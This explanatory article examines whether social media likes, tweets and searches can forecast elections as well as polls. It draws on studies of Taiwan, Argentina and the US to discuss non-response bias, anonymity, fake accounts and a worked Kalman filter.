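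Surveys of social media users help to separate the question of who is online from the question of what a click means. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compares two surveys in India with official records of first vaccine doses between May and September 2021. The COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey recruited people through Facebook and had a median sample of 25,000, while the polling company CVoter used a designed sample with a median of 2,700. Both surveys overestimated vaccination, and the Facebook survey was further off. Because both asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated, with no likes or searches to interpret, the difference between them most likely came from who took part. The size of the error does not carry over to voting in Taiwan, because vaccination differs from voting and a smaller share of the population uses Facebook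 in India than in Taiwan.

### Whether online users can stand in for other voters

Xie and colleagues accept that internet users are not the whole electorate, but argue that the effect on their forecast was small. They reason that people who follow a campaign closely online are likely to vote, so they make up a large part of the real electorate. They add that people who are rarely online still hear what is said there from relatives, newspapers and television, so their opinions move closer to those of internet users.

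Evidence on turnout from other countries does not favour the first argument. Mellon and Prosser found that British social media users were more interested in politics than non-users but less likely to vote, and FTI Consulting describes American users the same way. The argument could still hold, because Xie and colleagues are talking about users who follow the campaign, and someone who likes a candidate's posts every week is surely more likely to vote than the average Facebook user.

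But high turnout among the people counted would show only that they belong to the electorate, not that they resemble the rest of it. Nearly all the supporters who praised Germany's Pirate Party on Twitter in 2013 may well have voted, yet the party had 38% of the positive hashtags and 2% of the vote.

The second argument is flawed because people can hear the same news and draw different conclusions from it. A grandmother in Tainan may learn from her grandson what people on Facebook are saying about Tsai and still vote as she always has. Talk between generations could make offline voters' opinions rise and fall with those of online voters while leaving a constant gap between them. The British figures fit a persistent gap better than convergence, since the gap between Twitter users and other voters widened between 2015 and 2017, when newspapers and broadcasters were constantly reporting on Twitter.

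Their best evidence is the accuracy of the forecast itself. On the day before the vote, the online-only forecast missed no candidate's share by more than 2.59 points. That is hard to reconcile with a very large bias in the combined signal, but it is much weaker evidence that internet users in general were representative. The forecast became much less accurate when it used comments instead of likes, which is hard to explain if online opinion had spread through the whole electorate. Early in the final fortnight, the forecast was also more accurate when the researchers used polls for older voters, which suggests that those voters differed from the online signal at that point.

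A forecaster could test the second argument directly by asking poll respondents whether they use the internet and comparing users with non-users each week. If people offline were converging on the views of people online, the gap in their support for each candidate would shrink as the election approached.

### The people who do not answer

The choice between landlines and mobile phones determines which voters a telephone poll can reach. If a quarter of voters have only a mobile phone, and their support for a candidate is 12 points higher than other voters', a landline poll will understate that candidate's support by 3 points even if nobody refuses an interview. In Taiwan, TVBS was already calling both kinds of number in 2019. In November 2023, two opposition parties, the Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party, agreed to compare polls to decide who would lead a joint presidential ticket.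 Ko Wen-je of the Taiwan People's Party drew much of his support from young voters, whom landline polls underrepresent, so the result could depend on which polls the parties chose. The parties disagreed about how to apply the margin of error, and each registered its own candidate.

Non-response has become the larger problem in American polling. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) cites response rates for Pew Research Center's telephone polls that fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2016. For a set of polls in six states in spring 2024, the *New York Times* and Siena College called about 410,000 voters and interviewed 4,097, or 1%. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes rates below 2% as common in recent US election polls. Statisticians already worry about the response rate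 for the US government's monthly household survey on employment, which was much higher, at 67% in July 2025.

A low response rate does not by itself make a poll wrong. If the 1% who answer were a random 1%, the poll would be as good as one in which everybody answered. The error depends on whether people's willingness to answer is correlated with how they vote, and pollsters try to correct for this by weighting.

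An example shows what weighting can and cannot do. Suppose half of all voters are graduates, and 40% of graduates and 60% of other voters support candidate A, so A has 50% overall. Graduates are more willing to answer the poll, so 800 graduates and 200 other voters respond.

| People who answered | A among graduates | A among others | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of their group | 40% | 60% | 44% | 50% |
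| Less keen on A in both groups | 35% | 55% | 39% | 45% |
| Keener on A among non-graduates only | 40% | 70% | 46% | 55% |

In the first row, weighting removes the whole error. In the second, A's supporters are less willing to answer at every level of education, so weighting by education leaves an error of 5 points. In the third, weighting makes the estimate slightly worse, because two errors had been partly offsetting each other and the weights remove only one. The pollster cannot tell from the unweighted and weighted figures which of the three cases applies.

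Pollsters can add more variables, such as how people voted last time, and hope that within each narrower group those who answer resemble those who do not. Dominitz and Manski argue that there is no general reason to expect this assumption to become more accurate as pollsters add variables, although statisticians often defend it that way. Meng's objection is practical. In an electorate of 137 million voters, matching the quality of a random sample would mean reducing the correlation to about 0.00008, and he sees little chance that estimated weights could achieve this.

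### How far polls have missed

Past election results show how much error remains after weighting. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues studied 4,221 late polls in US states and reported the error separately for three kinds of election. For each error, the last column of the table gives the size of a random sample that would typically be off by as much.

| Office | Polls | Root mean square error | Error expected from sampling alone | 95% intervals that contained the result | Equivalent random sample |
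|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 1,496 | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 88% | 400 |
| Senator | 1,646 | 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 73% | 183 |
| Governor | 1,079 | 3.9 points | 2.1 points | 74% | 164 |

Sampling alone would have given polls for senator and governor the errors expected of random samples of roughly 600, but their actual errors matched those of samples less than a third that size. Presidential polls did much better. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that turnout may be easier to predict in presidential elections, and that pollsters may take more care with polls that get more attention.

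The researchers also checked whether polls of the same election shared an error or were just more scattered than the sampling formula implies. They simulated unbiased polls with half the real number of respondents, which doubles the variance. The averages of the simulated polls were still closer to the results than the averages of the real ones, especially in elections for senator and governor, so scatter alone could not explain the misses. The shared error was smaller in presidential elections, for which *Survey Statistics* gives an average of 1 point from 2000 to 2012, half the figure for all the elections.

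These polls all date from before response rates fell to 1 or 2%. In a newer study, researchers commenting on *Survey Statistics* report that they applied a similar method to 6,375 polls from 318 US Senate elections between 1990 and 2022, and found that errors had become smaller but more uniform. Pollsters therefore seem to have coped with falling response rates better than the rates would suggest. The growing uniformity is less welcome, because averaging polls cannot remove an error they share.

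Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, used Meng's formula to measure the correlation in the 2024 US presidential election. The data come from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American adults. Its organisers choose respondents by matching. They draw a person from census data, then look in the online panel of the polling company YouGov for the member most similar in sex, race and other traits. Chooi left out the survey's published weights because the organisers calculated them after the election, using its result.

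Matching people on demographic traits did not remove the bias. The matched sample understated Trump's vote in every state, with a root mean square error of 13 points, compared with 5 for Harris. Among all respondents, the correlation between taking part and voting for Trump averaged −0.0044. The survey interviewed about one voter in 3,000, which makes the multiplier about 55, so this correlation produces an error of roughly 12 points. Adjusted for turnout, the correlation was −0.0030 for Trump and +0.0013 for Harris. Meng estimated −0.0045 for Trump from the 2016 edition of the survey.

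Part of the 13 points comes from how the shares were calculated, not from missing voters. About 13% of respondents chose another candidate, were unsure or did not intend to vote, and keeping them in the total lowers the share of both main candidates. An unbiased sample should therefore have put Harris below her final share, so her small error is a little misleading. Chooi shows that undecided respondents do not explain the whole gap for Trump, because his share remains too low even if all of them are added to it.

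Published national polls had a much smaller error than 13 points. An average of 25 of them had Harris ahead by 1.6 points, and Trump won by 1.5, so they missed the lead by 3.1 points and each candidate's share by about 1.5. A national average is easier to get right than 50 separate states, but the difference is large enough to suggest that pollsters' adjustments removed most of the bias in their raw samples.

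Chooi calculates effective sample sizes of 12 to 27 for all the states, from Vermont with 85 respondents to Texas with 4,222. This similarity comes from the method, so it does not show that each state's estimate was equally bad. The published numbers fit a calculation that uses the same average correlation for every state, and because the survey reached a similar fraction of voters everywhere, the results had to be similar.

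The same calculation implies that a survey in Pennsylvania would need about 130,000 respondents to match a random sample of 1,000. Even that may be too few, because the calculation holds the correlation constant as the survey grows. If Trump's supporters remained, say, a fifth less willing to take part than other voters, the correlation would rise with the sample size, and extra respondents would not reduce the bias.

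### How wide the error could be

Past errors are a guide only if the people who refuse in this election resemble those who refused in earlier ones. Dominitz and Manski instead ask what we can learn from a poll if we assume nothing about the people who did not answer. Their example is a national poll by the *New York Times* and Siena College, from 28 June to 2 July 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of 1.4%. Among those who chose between the two candidates, 54.4% preferred Trump to Biden.

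Trump's true support could have been anywhere from less than 1% (0.544 × 0.014), if no nonrespondents preferred him, to over 99%, if all of them did. Dominitz and Manski use the midpoint of this range as their estimate. They define the total margin of error as the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, which includes bias as well as chance error, and then examine how much the margin shrinks as they add assumptions.

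| Assumption about people who did not respond | Estimate for Trump | Total margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | ±49.3 |
| Between 30% and 70% prefer Trump | 50.1% | ±19.7 |
| Their support for Trump is the same as respondents' or up to 10 points lower | 49.5% | ±5.1 |
| They are the same as respondents | 54.4% | ±1.3 |

The last row looks more precise than the usual 2.5-point margin for a poll of this size because the total margin is comparable to one standard error, not to a 95% interval. The fair comparison is therefore between 1.3 and 5.1 points. Fairly mild doubt about the people who did not respond makes the margin four times as wide and turns Trump's clear lead into a virtual tie. No election tested these estimates, because Biden withdrew three weeks later.

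The first row is logically correct but of little practical use. A poll with a response rate of 1% could be wrong by 49 points, but such polls have not been. Since nearly everyone is a non-respondent, an error of 3.5 points means that non-respondents differ from the weighted respondents by about 3.5 points. By that standard, the 10-point range in the third row is cautious but not absurd. However, Dominitz and Manski argue against simply taking the number from the historical record, because that evidence is only as credible as the assumption that elections remain similar over time. The second row also has a weakness, because its range of 30 to 70% rests on a Pew Research Center survey about party loyalty that itself had a response rate of 4%.

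Nobody seems to have calculated such bounds for online signals, but they would be no narrower than those for polls. Even if a fifth of voters had liked a candidate's post, the votes of the other four fifths would be unknown, leaving a range of 80 points. Forecasters also have less past data to help them narrow that range than they do for polls.

### Comparing the two biases

Errors in polls and online data can offset each other when the two sources miss different voters. Their age biases tend to do so, because social media users are younger than the electorate, while older people are more willing to take surveys and easier to reach by landline. But graduates are over-represented in both sources. If a candidate does badly among voters without a degree, both will tend to overstate that candidate's support, and combining them will not help unless the pollster weights by education. Both sources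 probably also under-represent people with little interest in politics, who are less likely to like candidates' posts or complete a fifteen-minute interview about the election.

The direction of the error is also hard to predict from past elections. In US state elections from 1998 to 2014, polls favoured neither party overall, but in 2016 and 2024 they understated Trump's support. Online signals tend to favour the party with the most active supporters on the platform, and which party that is can change from one election to the next.

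Polling errors are clearly more consistent in size than errors from online signals. Late polls usually miss a candidate's share by 2 to 4 points, while online errors range from under 3 points in Taiwan's combined forecast to an average of 17 for positive hashtags in Germany. In principle, forecasters who combine sources should weight them by reliability. Meng concludes that small, high-quality sources should get far more weight than their size suggests. The 2 million likers from the first example had a typical error of 5 points, which gives them an effective sample size of about 100. A US state poll has a typical error of 3.5 points and an effective sample size of about 200, so it should get two thirds of the weight, although it has perhaps 600 respondents.

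| How the two errors are related | Error of the weighted average |
|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 0.7 points |
| Unrelated | 2.9 points |
| Same direction | 4.0 points |

The average beats the poll alone in the first two cases and is worse in the third.

Forecasters cannot tell which case applies from the current campaign's data alone. A sample contains only people who were counted, so it gives no direct information about how being counted is related to the vote. Han and colleagues likewise note that an error shared by all the polls cannot be identified from the polls of one campaign, and they start their forecasting model from the expectation that this error is zero.

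Data from earlier elections can help correct a sample. Chooi used the average correlation for Trump from the 2016 survey to correct the 2024 sample, which reduced the error from 13 points to 5. This worked because the candidate and the survey were the same in both years, and Chooi warns that the correlation may change in future. Pollsters in many countries have decades of results to use for such corrections, but data on a platform's likes may cover only one or two earlier elections, with different candidates and a different set of users.

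Before the vote, a forecaster can measure only the difference between the two sources. If likes put A at 54% and polls put A at 50%, the likes may be 4 points too high, the polls may be 4 points too low, or both may be too high, the likes by 6 points and the polls by 2. If both put A at 52%, they may both be right, or they may be missing the same people.

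## Judging how anonymity changes what people reveal

Polls can also go wrong because respondents hide their views. Xie and colleagues suggest that social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of, is one reason their online-only forecast beat most of Taiwan's final polls. They argue that people express their opinions freely on the internet because they are anonymous, whereas in a telephone poll they have to tell an interviewer. They did not test this explanation.

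The errors in Taiwan's polls seem more likely to have come from some voters deciding late and others giving up on Soong, who had no chance of winning, than from people hiding their views. The final TVBS forecast put Tsai 4 points too low and Soong 3 points too high. Social desirability bias would explain this only if Tsai's supporters were embarrassed to admit backing a candidate who had led all of TVBS's polls since October.

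### Three meanings of anonymity

The argument conflates three questions: whether an interviewer hears the answer, whether friends or the public can see it, and whether a forecaster can count each person once and exclude people who cannot vote. Either kind of audience may make people less honest. Counting people is a separate problem, which anonymity usually makes harder.

| Source | Does an interviewer hear it? | Can friends or the public see it? | Can a forecaster count each voter once? |
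|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | No | No | No. Google removes quick repeats but does not reveal who searched |
| Visits to a campaign page | No | No | No |
| Facebook likes | No | Yes | Partly. Each account can like a post once, but its owner may have no vote |
| Facebook comments | No | Yes | Partly, if the forecaster counts accounts instead of comments |
| Live telephone interview | Yes | Only if someone overhears | Mostly, though respondents may misstate whether they can vote |
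| Automated telephone interview | No | Only if someone overhears | Mostly, though anyone in the household can press the keys |
| Face-to-face interview | Yes, and sees the respondent | Only if someone overhears | Mostly, as with a live telephone interview |

Likes, the strongest signal in the Taiwanese study, were not anonymous. Facebook gave Xie and colleagues the user IDs of everyone who liked each post. Facebook also asks people to use their everyday names, and friends could see what a user had liked. A Kuomintang supporter whose friends all favoured Tsai might have told a pollster about their support in confidence but never shown it publicly with a like.

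By the researchers' measure, likes were the strongest signal throughout. Searches became the second strongest only about a month before the vote, and page visits contributed little. If anonymity explained the forecast's success, searches and page visits should have been the strongest signals, since neither has an audience.

### Whether people are more honest without an interviewer

There is good evidence that people admit more embarrassing facts when no interviewer is listening. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned recent university graduates to a live telephone interview, an automated one or a web questionnaire. They asked about sensitive matters such as poor grades and compared the answers with university records. Without such records, researchers cannot tell whether a method makes people more honest or just attracts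 different people. Graduates admitted more and answered more accurately on the web than with a live interviewer, and the automated calls fell in between.

More anonymity does not always make people more honest. In an experiment by Jäckle and colleagues within the European Social Survey, people interviewed by telephone were far more likely to give socially desirable answers than people interviewed face to face, even though a face-to-face interviewer can see the respondent. People may find it easier to trust an interviewer they meet in person.

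Neither experiment measures how much of a polling error comes from dishonest answers about voting. Most people are probably less embarrassed about supporting a major party than about failing a course. Embarrassment should affect answers most for a candidate whom many people consider unacceptable, which is why most of the research concerns Donald Trump.

### Lying, withholding and refusing

A poll can undercount a candidate's supporters because they name someone else, say they are undecided, or never answer the phone. The result looks the same to the pollster in each case. A more private questionnaire may draw honest answers from people who would lie to an interviewer, but it does nothing about people who refuse to take part.

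A list experiment can detect hidden support without asking anyone to reveal it. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see a list of unrelated statements and report only how many apply to them. The other half see the same list with a statement that they support Trump added. If the first group reports 2.0 statements on average and the second 2.3, about 30% support Trump, but nobody can tell which respondents do.

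Coppock (2017), in *Did Shy Trump Supporters Bias the 2016 Polls?*, ran a list experiment with 5,290 American adults in September 2016. When asked directly, 32.5% said they supported Trump, while the list experiment gave an estimate of 29.6%. If supporters had been hiding their views, the list experiment should have given the higher figure. List experiments are imprecise, though. If respondents' counts typically differ from the average by about one statement, the margin of error is about 5 points. The result is good evidence against a large hidden vote, but it can't rule out one of 2 points. *Errata On Coppock (2017)* corrects four numbers in the paper, none of which changes a conclusion.

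Other researchers saw signs of hidden support. Good Authority's *Why the polls missed in 2016* describes two Cornell University surveys from October 2016, one online with 1,541 respondents and one by telephone with 625. More than 20% of respondents named neither Trump nor Hillary Clinton, and the researchers suspected that some of them were Trump supporters who did not want to say so. But this group also includes people who preferred a minor candidate or had not decided. Coppock's list should have detected supporters who were only unwilling to name Trump, since they could have included the statement in their count without revealing their choice.

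The USC Schaeffer Center's *Could "Shy" Trump Voters' Discomfort With Disclosing Candidate Choice Have Skewed Telephone Polls?* uses a poll that asked people how comfortable they felt about revealing their choice to friends, family, acquaintances and pollsters, audiences that Xie and colleagues group together. The researchers consider the answers consistent with a hidden Trump vote. However, people who feel uncomfortable telling a pollster their choice may still answer truthfully. Although people answered this poll without an interviewer, it ended with Trump about 3 points ahead nationally, and Clinton won the national vote by 2.

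The evidence on the 2020 polls points more towards people refusing to take part than towards people hiding their views. *The Shy Respondent and Propensity to Participate in Surveys* reports on a review by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body. The reviewers concluded that reluctance to admit supporting Trump had not caused the polling error. They thought it plausible that his supporters were less likely to take part, but could not check this directly because nobody knew how the people who refused had voted.

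The 2024 data that Chooi analysed fit the same explanation. The respondents came from an online panel, so no interviewer heard their answers, yet the sample still understated Trump's vote in every state. Among respondents whose turnout the survey had validated, the error was 12 points. Some respondents may have lied on the web form, and Chooi's calculation cannot separate them from supporters who never joined the panel. But if interviewers had been the main problem, a survey without them should have come much closer to the actual vote.

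### Hidden voters in Argentina

Zhou, Serafino and colleagues make the strongest claim for hidden voters in *Why polls fail to predict elections* (2021). They had access to the raw data of Elypsis, an Argentine polling company. Elypsis had put President Mauricio Macri 1 point ahead in the national primary of 11 August 2019, but Alberto Fernández beat him by 16 points. Voting was compulsory and each of the two main parties had only one candidate, so the primary worked as a rehearsal for the presidential election in October.

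After the primary, Elypsis went back to 1,900 people it had polled beforehand and asked how they had voted. About 18% gave an answer that did not match their earlier one. The table shows rounded figures for some of the groups.

| Answer before the vote | Later reported voting for Fernández | For Macri | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández | 91% | 2% | 8% |
| Macri | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| Roberto Lavagna (a third candidate) | 19% | 9% | 72% |
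| Unknown or others | 53% | 11% | 36% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the polls failed mainly because of social desirability bias. They argue that people concealed their support for Fernández's running mate, the former president Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, who faced corruption allegations. They estimate that hidden votes could account for up to 10 points of the gap between forecast and result.

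Elypsis combined automated calls to landlines with an online survey of volunteers recruited through Facebook, so respondents never spoke to a live interviewer. If they still hid their views, removing the interviewer was not enough to make them answer honestly.

Many people who changed their answers may not have been hiding anything. If a tenth of respondents were in the "unknown or others" row, their later votes would have added about 4 points to Fernández's lead, and the undecided people among them had not lied. Among people aged 16 to 30, 33% changed their answer, compared with 10 to 13% in the older groups, possibly because young people decided later. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of the change came at the last minute.

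Among people who changed their answers, only 20% had a positive view of Cristina Fernández and 48% had a negative one, compared with 45% and 43% among people whose answers matched. If the people who changed their answers were hiding support for a controversial politician, more of them should have viewed her positively. In addition, 35% of them gave no opinion of Alberto Fernández, which suggests they had paid little attention rather than that they were concealing something.

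The comparison also treats the later answer as the truth. After an election, some people falsely claim to have voted for the winner. If a few Macri voters did this after Fernández's 16-point victory, the social desirability bias was in the second survey, not the first. Elypsis had also reached very few people under 30 before the primary, which is an obvious cause of its error even if nobody lied.

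### Forecasting the Argentine vote from Twitter

Zhou and colleagues propose Twitter as a replacement for polls, on the assumption that people speak freely when nobody has asked them a question. They collected about 110 million tweets from 6.3 million users between March and October 2019. After removing automated accounts, they labelled the most common hashtags by the candidate each one favoured. They used tweets with these hashtags to train a statistical model, which then classified the rest. The model agreed with the hashtag labels in 83% of test cases. They counted each user once, as a supporter of the candidate whom most of that user's classified tweets favoured.

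When the researchers used only the last 14 days of tweets, their forecast resembled the polls and missed the size of Fernández's lead. When they used all tweets since March, it came close to the result. Neither version involved interviewers, so anonymity cannot explain the difference. Many of the Twitter users were not anonymous anyway. To correct for age and sex, the researchers applied facial analysis to profile pictures and obtained these details for more than 400,000 users.

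The October election was a fairer test, because Zhou and Makse (2019), in *Artificial intelligence for elections*, published a forecast three days before it.

| | Fernández | Macri | Others | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the vote | 47.5 | 30.9 | 21.6 | 6.7 |
| Average of three models, published in 2021 | 48.0 | 35.4 | 16.6 | 3.4 |
| Official result | 48.2 | 40.3 | 11.5 | |

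The forecast was very accurate for Fernández but put Macri more than 9 points too low. One reason is that the model counted users whose tweets it could not assign to either main candidate as supporters of "others". The later models did better, but the researchers already knew the result when they published them. The one real forecast had a much larger error than a typical late poll, even though the users were not talking to an interviewer.

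### What people search for in private

Searches fit the anonymity argument better than tweets or likes, because people usually search alone and nobody else sees what they type. Stephens-Davidowitz (2014), in *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate*, notes that more of Americans' Google searches include the word "porn" than "weather". Yet only about 20% of Americans tell the General Social Survey, a long-running interview survey, that they have watched a pornographic film in the past year.

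Stephens-Davidowitz used searches to estimate how many votes racial prejudice had cost Barack Obama. For each American media market, he measured the percentage of searches between 2004 and 2007 that contained a racial slur and compared it with Obama's vote share, allowing for how well John Kerry, the previous Democratic candidate, had done there. Obama did worse than expected where such searches were common. Stephens-Davidowitz estimated that Obama lost 4.2 percentage points in 2008 and 4.0 in 2012, compared with what he would have won if the whole country had been as tolerant as its most tolerant areas. He describes these losses as 1.5 to 3 times the estimates from surveys.

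The New Republic's *Study: Racism Cost Obama Millions of Votes. Unlikely.* argues that Democrats had been losing ground in the South and Appalachia long before Obama, so many other Democrats would have done badly there too. This objection is not decisive, because Stephens-Davidowitz controlled for long-term trends and found no similar pattern in votes for the House of Representatives. The American Prospect points to two survey-based studies that also put Obama's loss from racism at about 5 points, which suggests that many people will admit to prejudice when asked.

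Even if his estimate is right, it concerns an attitude that people have good reason to hide and a search term that expresses it fairly clearly. A search for "Tsai Ing-wen" doesn't reveal the searcher's attitude towards her, however private the search is.

Search data are more promising for forecasting turnout, because people often exaggerate their intention to vote. Stephens-Davidowitz (2013), in *Who Will Vote?*, cites a finding that 67% of nonvoters had told pollsters they were almost certain to vote. He compared the share of searches containing "vote" or "voting" in October with the share four years earlier. In 2008 and 2010, the change explained 20 to 40% of the variation between states in how much turnout rose or fell. The predictions he published before the 2012 election were fairly good for the differences between states. But he assumed that a national fall in these searches did not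 indicate lower turnout, and turnout fell.

Predicting who would vote did not reliably help predict how they would vote. In the 2010 midterm elections, Democrats tended to beat their polls where voting-related searches had risen, but this pattern did not hold in the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections.

### Fake accounts and people who cannot vote

When a source does not record who its users are, researchers cannot exclude those who are ineligible to vote. Google let Xie and colleagues restrict searches to Taiwan, but the data still included foreign residents and teenagers below the voting age of 20. They mention no such restriction for visits to the campaign pages, so visits from Shanghai or Los Angeles may have counted as much as visits from Taipei.

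Zhou and colleagues classed an account as automated if it did not post through one of Twitter's official applications. On an average day, they found 732 such accounts and 2,243 tweets from them, about 0.9% of users and 0.8% of tweets. Even if all these tweets had favoured the same candidate, they would have moved an evenly divided count by only about 0.4 points. But the filter would miss automated accounts that imitate an official application, as well as people paid to post by hand, so the rate is probably a minimum.

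Organised commenting can have a much larger effect over a few days. Xie and colleagues date the flood of hostile comments on Tsai's page to 11–13 November 2015, and tweets from those days refer to more than ten thousand comments. Three days make up a tenth of a 30-day average, so if Tsai's share of comments rose from 60% to 90% on those days, her comment signal would have been 3 points too high for about a month.

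The flood of hostile comments may also explain why comments and likes began to move together only after 14 December, which the researchers interpret as the two signals converging. The last day of the flood dropped out of the 30-day average on 13 December, so the signals may have started to agree only because the hostile comments no longer counted.

Likes are harder to use for an attack, because liking a candidate's post helps that candidate. But a campaign can buy likes, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge without estimating how many were fake. If one candidate gets 10,000 likes per post and a rival gets 8,000, the rival could raise their share of likes from 44% to 50% by buying 2,000 more for each post. The researchers argue that the size of online data makes manipulation harder, but this is true only if fake likes are expensive compared with real ones. Because likes are not anonymous,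 the researchers could have used the user IDs to look for fakes, for example by finding groups of accounts that always liked the same posts.

Removing suspicious activity may not solve the problem either. In November 2024, Călin Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote, although most polls had put him below 10%. Declassified intelligence documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and in December the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Still, about 2 million people had voted for him, however artificial his online popularity was. A forecaster who ignored his TikTok numbers would have missed real support, but could not have used those numbers to tell how much of his online popularity was real.

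### Which signals the argument supports

The anonymity argument is strongest for searches, especially when people have something to hide and the search term reveals it. It also applies to page visits, although a visit is even weaker evidence of a person's opinion than a search. It does not apply to likes, because people's friends can see them, though likes may still be a good signal for other reasons.

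A forecaster who suspects that poll respondents are lying to interviewers could also move the poll online, which is simpler than replacing it. A web questionnaire removes the interviewer but still asks directly about the vote and counts each respondent once. To test this suspicion, a pollster could randomly assign people who have already agreed to take part to a live interview or a web form. If Tsai's support had been 2 points higher on the web form, dishonesty towards interviewers might have explained about half of the 4 points by which TVBS underestimated her. If her support had been the same in both groups, the interviewer would probably not have been the problem.

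## Combining several online signals into a daily estimate

Xie and colleagues had four daily shares for each Taiwanese candidate, from likes, tweets, searches and homepage traffic. They combined these with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate each day by weighing the previous day's estimate against new, noisy measurements. Some signals swung much more from day to day than others, and a simple average would have given the most erratic signal as much influence as the steadiest. Rudolf Kalman published the method in 1960, and *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (Chiani, Petris and Win, 2026) lists radar tracking, navigation and economics among its uses.

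### Predict, compare, update

The filter treats a candidate's true support as a number that changes a little from day to day and can't be observed directly. Each signal measures it with some error.

The forecaster first predicts that support today equals yesterday's estimate. This prediction is slightly less certain than that estimate, because opinion may have shifted overnight. The forecaster then compares the prediction with each of today's signals and moves it part of the way towards each one. The fraction of the gap closed is called the Kalman gain, and it is larger when the signal is more precise or the prediction is less certain.

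Suppose the prediction is 55%, with a typical error of 2 points. One signal gives 62% with a typical error of 4 points, and another gives 50% with a typical error of 8 points. If the errors are independent, each number should be weighted in proportion to 1 divided by its variance, which is the square of its typical error.

| | Share | Variance | 1/variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 55% | 4 | 0.250 | 0.76 |
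| First signal | 62% | 16 | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| Second signal | 50% | 64 | 0.016 | 0.05 |
| New estimate | 56.1% | 3.05 | 0.328 | 1 |

The first signal is 7 points above the prediction and raises the estimate by 0.19 × 7 = 1.3 points. The second is 5 points below the prediction and lowers the estimate by 0.2 points. The new estimate is 56.1%, and its variance is lower than that of the prediction or either signal.

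Chiani and colleagues show that the forecaster can also process the signals one at a time, which is easier to check by hand. The first signal has a gain of 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, which moves the estimate to 56.4% and reduces its variance to 3.2. The second has a gain of 3.2/(3.2 + 64) = 0.048, which lowers the estimate to 56.1%.

According to *Kalman Filter, Sensor Fusion, and Constrained Regression* (Jahja, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019), no other unbiased linear method has a smaller mean squared error than this procedure if all the errors average zero and are independent of each other and from one day to the next, and the forecaster knows their variances. Most doubts about the Taiwanese forecast concern these conditions.

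### The equations used in Taiwan

Xie and colleagues start with two assumptions, one about how support changes and one about how the signals relate to it:

x(c, k) = x(c, k − 1) + q(c, k)

s(i, c, k) = x(c, k) + r(i, c, k)

The prediction and its variance are then

x̂⁻(c, k) = x̂(c, k − 1)

p⁻(k) = p(k − 1) + σ²(k)

and the update is

x̂(c, k) = x̂⁻(c, k) + Σ g(i, k) × [s(i, c, k) − x̂⁻(c, k)], summed over the four signals i

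p(k) = p⁻(k) × [1 − Σ g(i, k)].

The four gains come from a single matrix formula:

g(k) = p⁻(k) hᵀ [p⁻(k) h hᵀ + R(k)]⁻¹.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x(c, k) | True support for candidate c on day k, which nobody observes |
| q(c, k) | The change in support since the day before, with mean zero and variance σ²(k) |
| s(i, c, k) | Candidate c's share of signal i on day k, averaged over 30 days |
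| r(i, c, k) | The error of that signal, with mean zero |
| R(k) | A 4 × 4 table with the variance of each signal's error and the covariance of each pair |
| x̂⁻(c, k), p⁻(k) | The prediction before the forecaster uses the day's signals, and its variance |
| x̂(c, k), p(k) | The estimate after the update, and its variance |
| g(i, k) | The Kalman gain of signal i; g(k) lists all four |
| h | A column of four ones (hᵀ is the same list written as a row) |

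When the signals' errors are independent, the matrix formula reduces to the weights in the worked example.

In its general form, the model has a coefficient for yesterday's support and one linking each signal to support. Xie and colleagues set all of these to 1, reasoning that signals and votes are both shares on the same scale. This is a strong assumption, because it implies that a candidate with 60% of the searches should have 60% of the vote, apart from random error. In Erokhin's 42 elections, the fitted line predicted only 49% of the vote for such a candidate.

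The researchers use the same variances for all three candidates, so the estimates add up to 100% every day as long as the starting shares did. But this also means the filter cannot give likes more weight for Tsai than for Soong, even if likes measured her support much better than his.

The model also contains no trend, so the forecast for election day is simply the current estimate.

### Measuring noise without the true shares

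The gains depend on how noisy each signal is and how fast support drifts, and a forecaster knows neither. Measuring a signal's noise directly requires comparing it with true support, which becomes known only on election night. Hendrickx, Arcucci and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting public opinion trends through Bayesian data assimilation*, had the same problem when they combined tweets and polls on the Brexit referendum.

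Xie and colleagues replace the missing true shares with the filter's own estimates. For the drift, they take the average squared change in the estimate from one day to the next, over the three candidates and all the days so far. For the noise, they use the gaps between the signals and the predictions:

noise variance of signal i = average of [s(i, c, j) − x̂⁻(c, j)]² − average of p⁻(j), over the candidates c and the days j up to k.

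The researchers subtract p⁻ because the prediction's own error makes up part of the gap. If searches typically differ from the prediction by 5 points and the prediction has a variance of 4, the noise variance is 5² − 4 = 21. Multiplying the gaps of two signals in the same way gives the covariance of their errors, which lets the filter allow for signals that err on the same days. The researchers recalculate everything daily and use the new values for the next day.

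The subtraction can give a negative variance, which is impossible. Akhlaghi, Zhou and Huang (2017), in *Adaptive Adjustment of Noise Covariance in Kalman Filter for Dynamic State Estimation*, therefore warn against this formula and use one that adds two terms instead. Xie and colleagues altered their drift formula to keep it positive, but not their noise formula. They also started the filter with a variance of 1 on a scale where shares run from 0 to 1, so the noise formula subtracts at least 1 on the first day. Even if a signal missed the prediction by 10 points every day, its squared gaps would take 100 days to add up to 1, and the filter ran for only 78. They presumably treated the first days differently from the rest.

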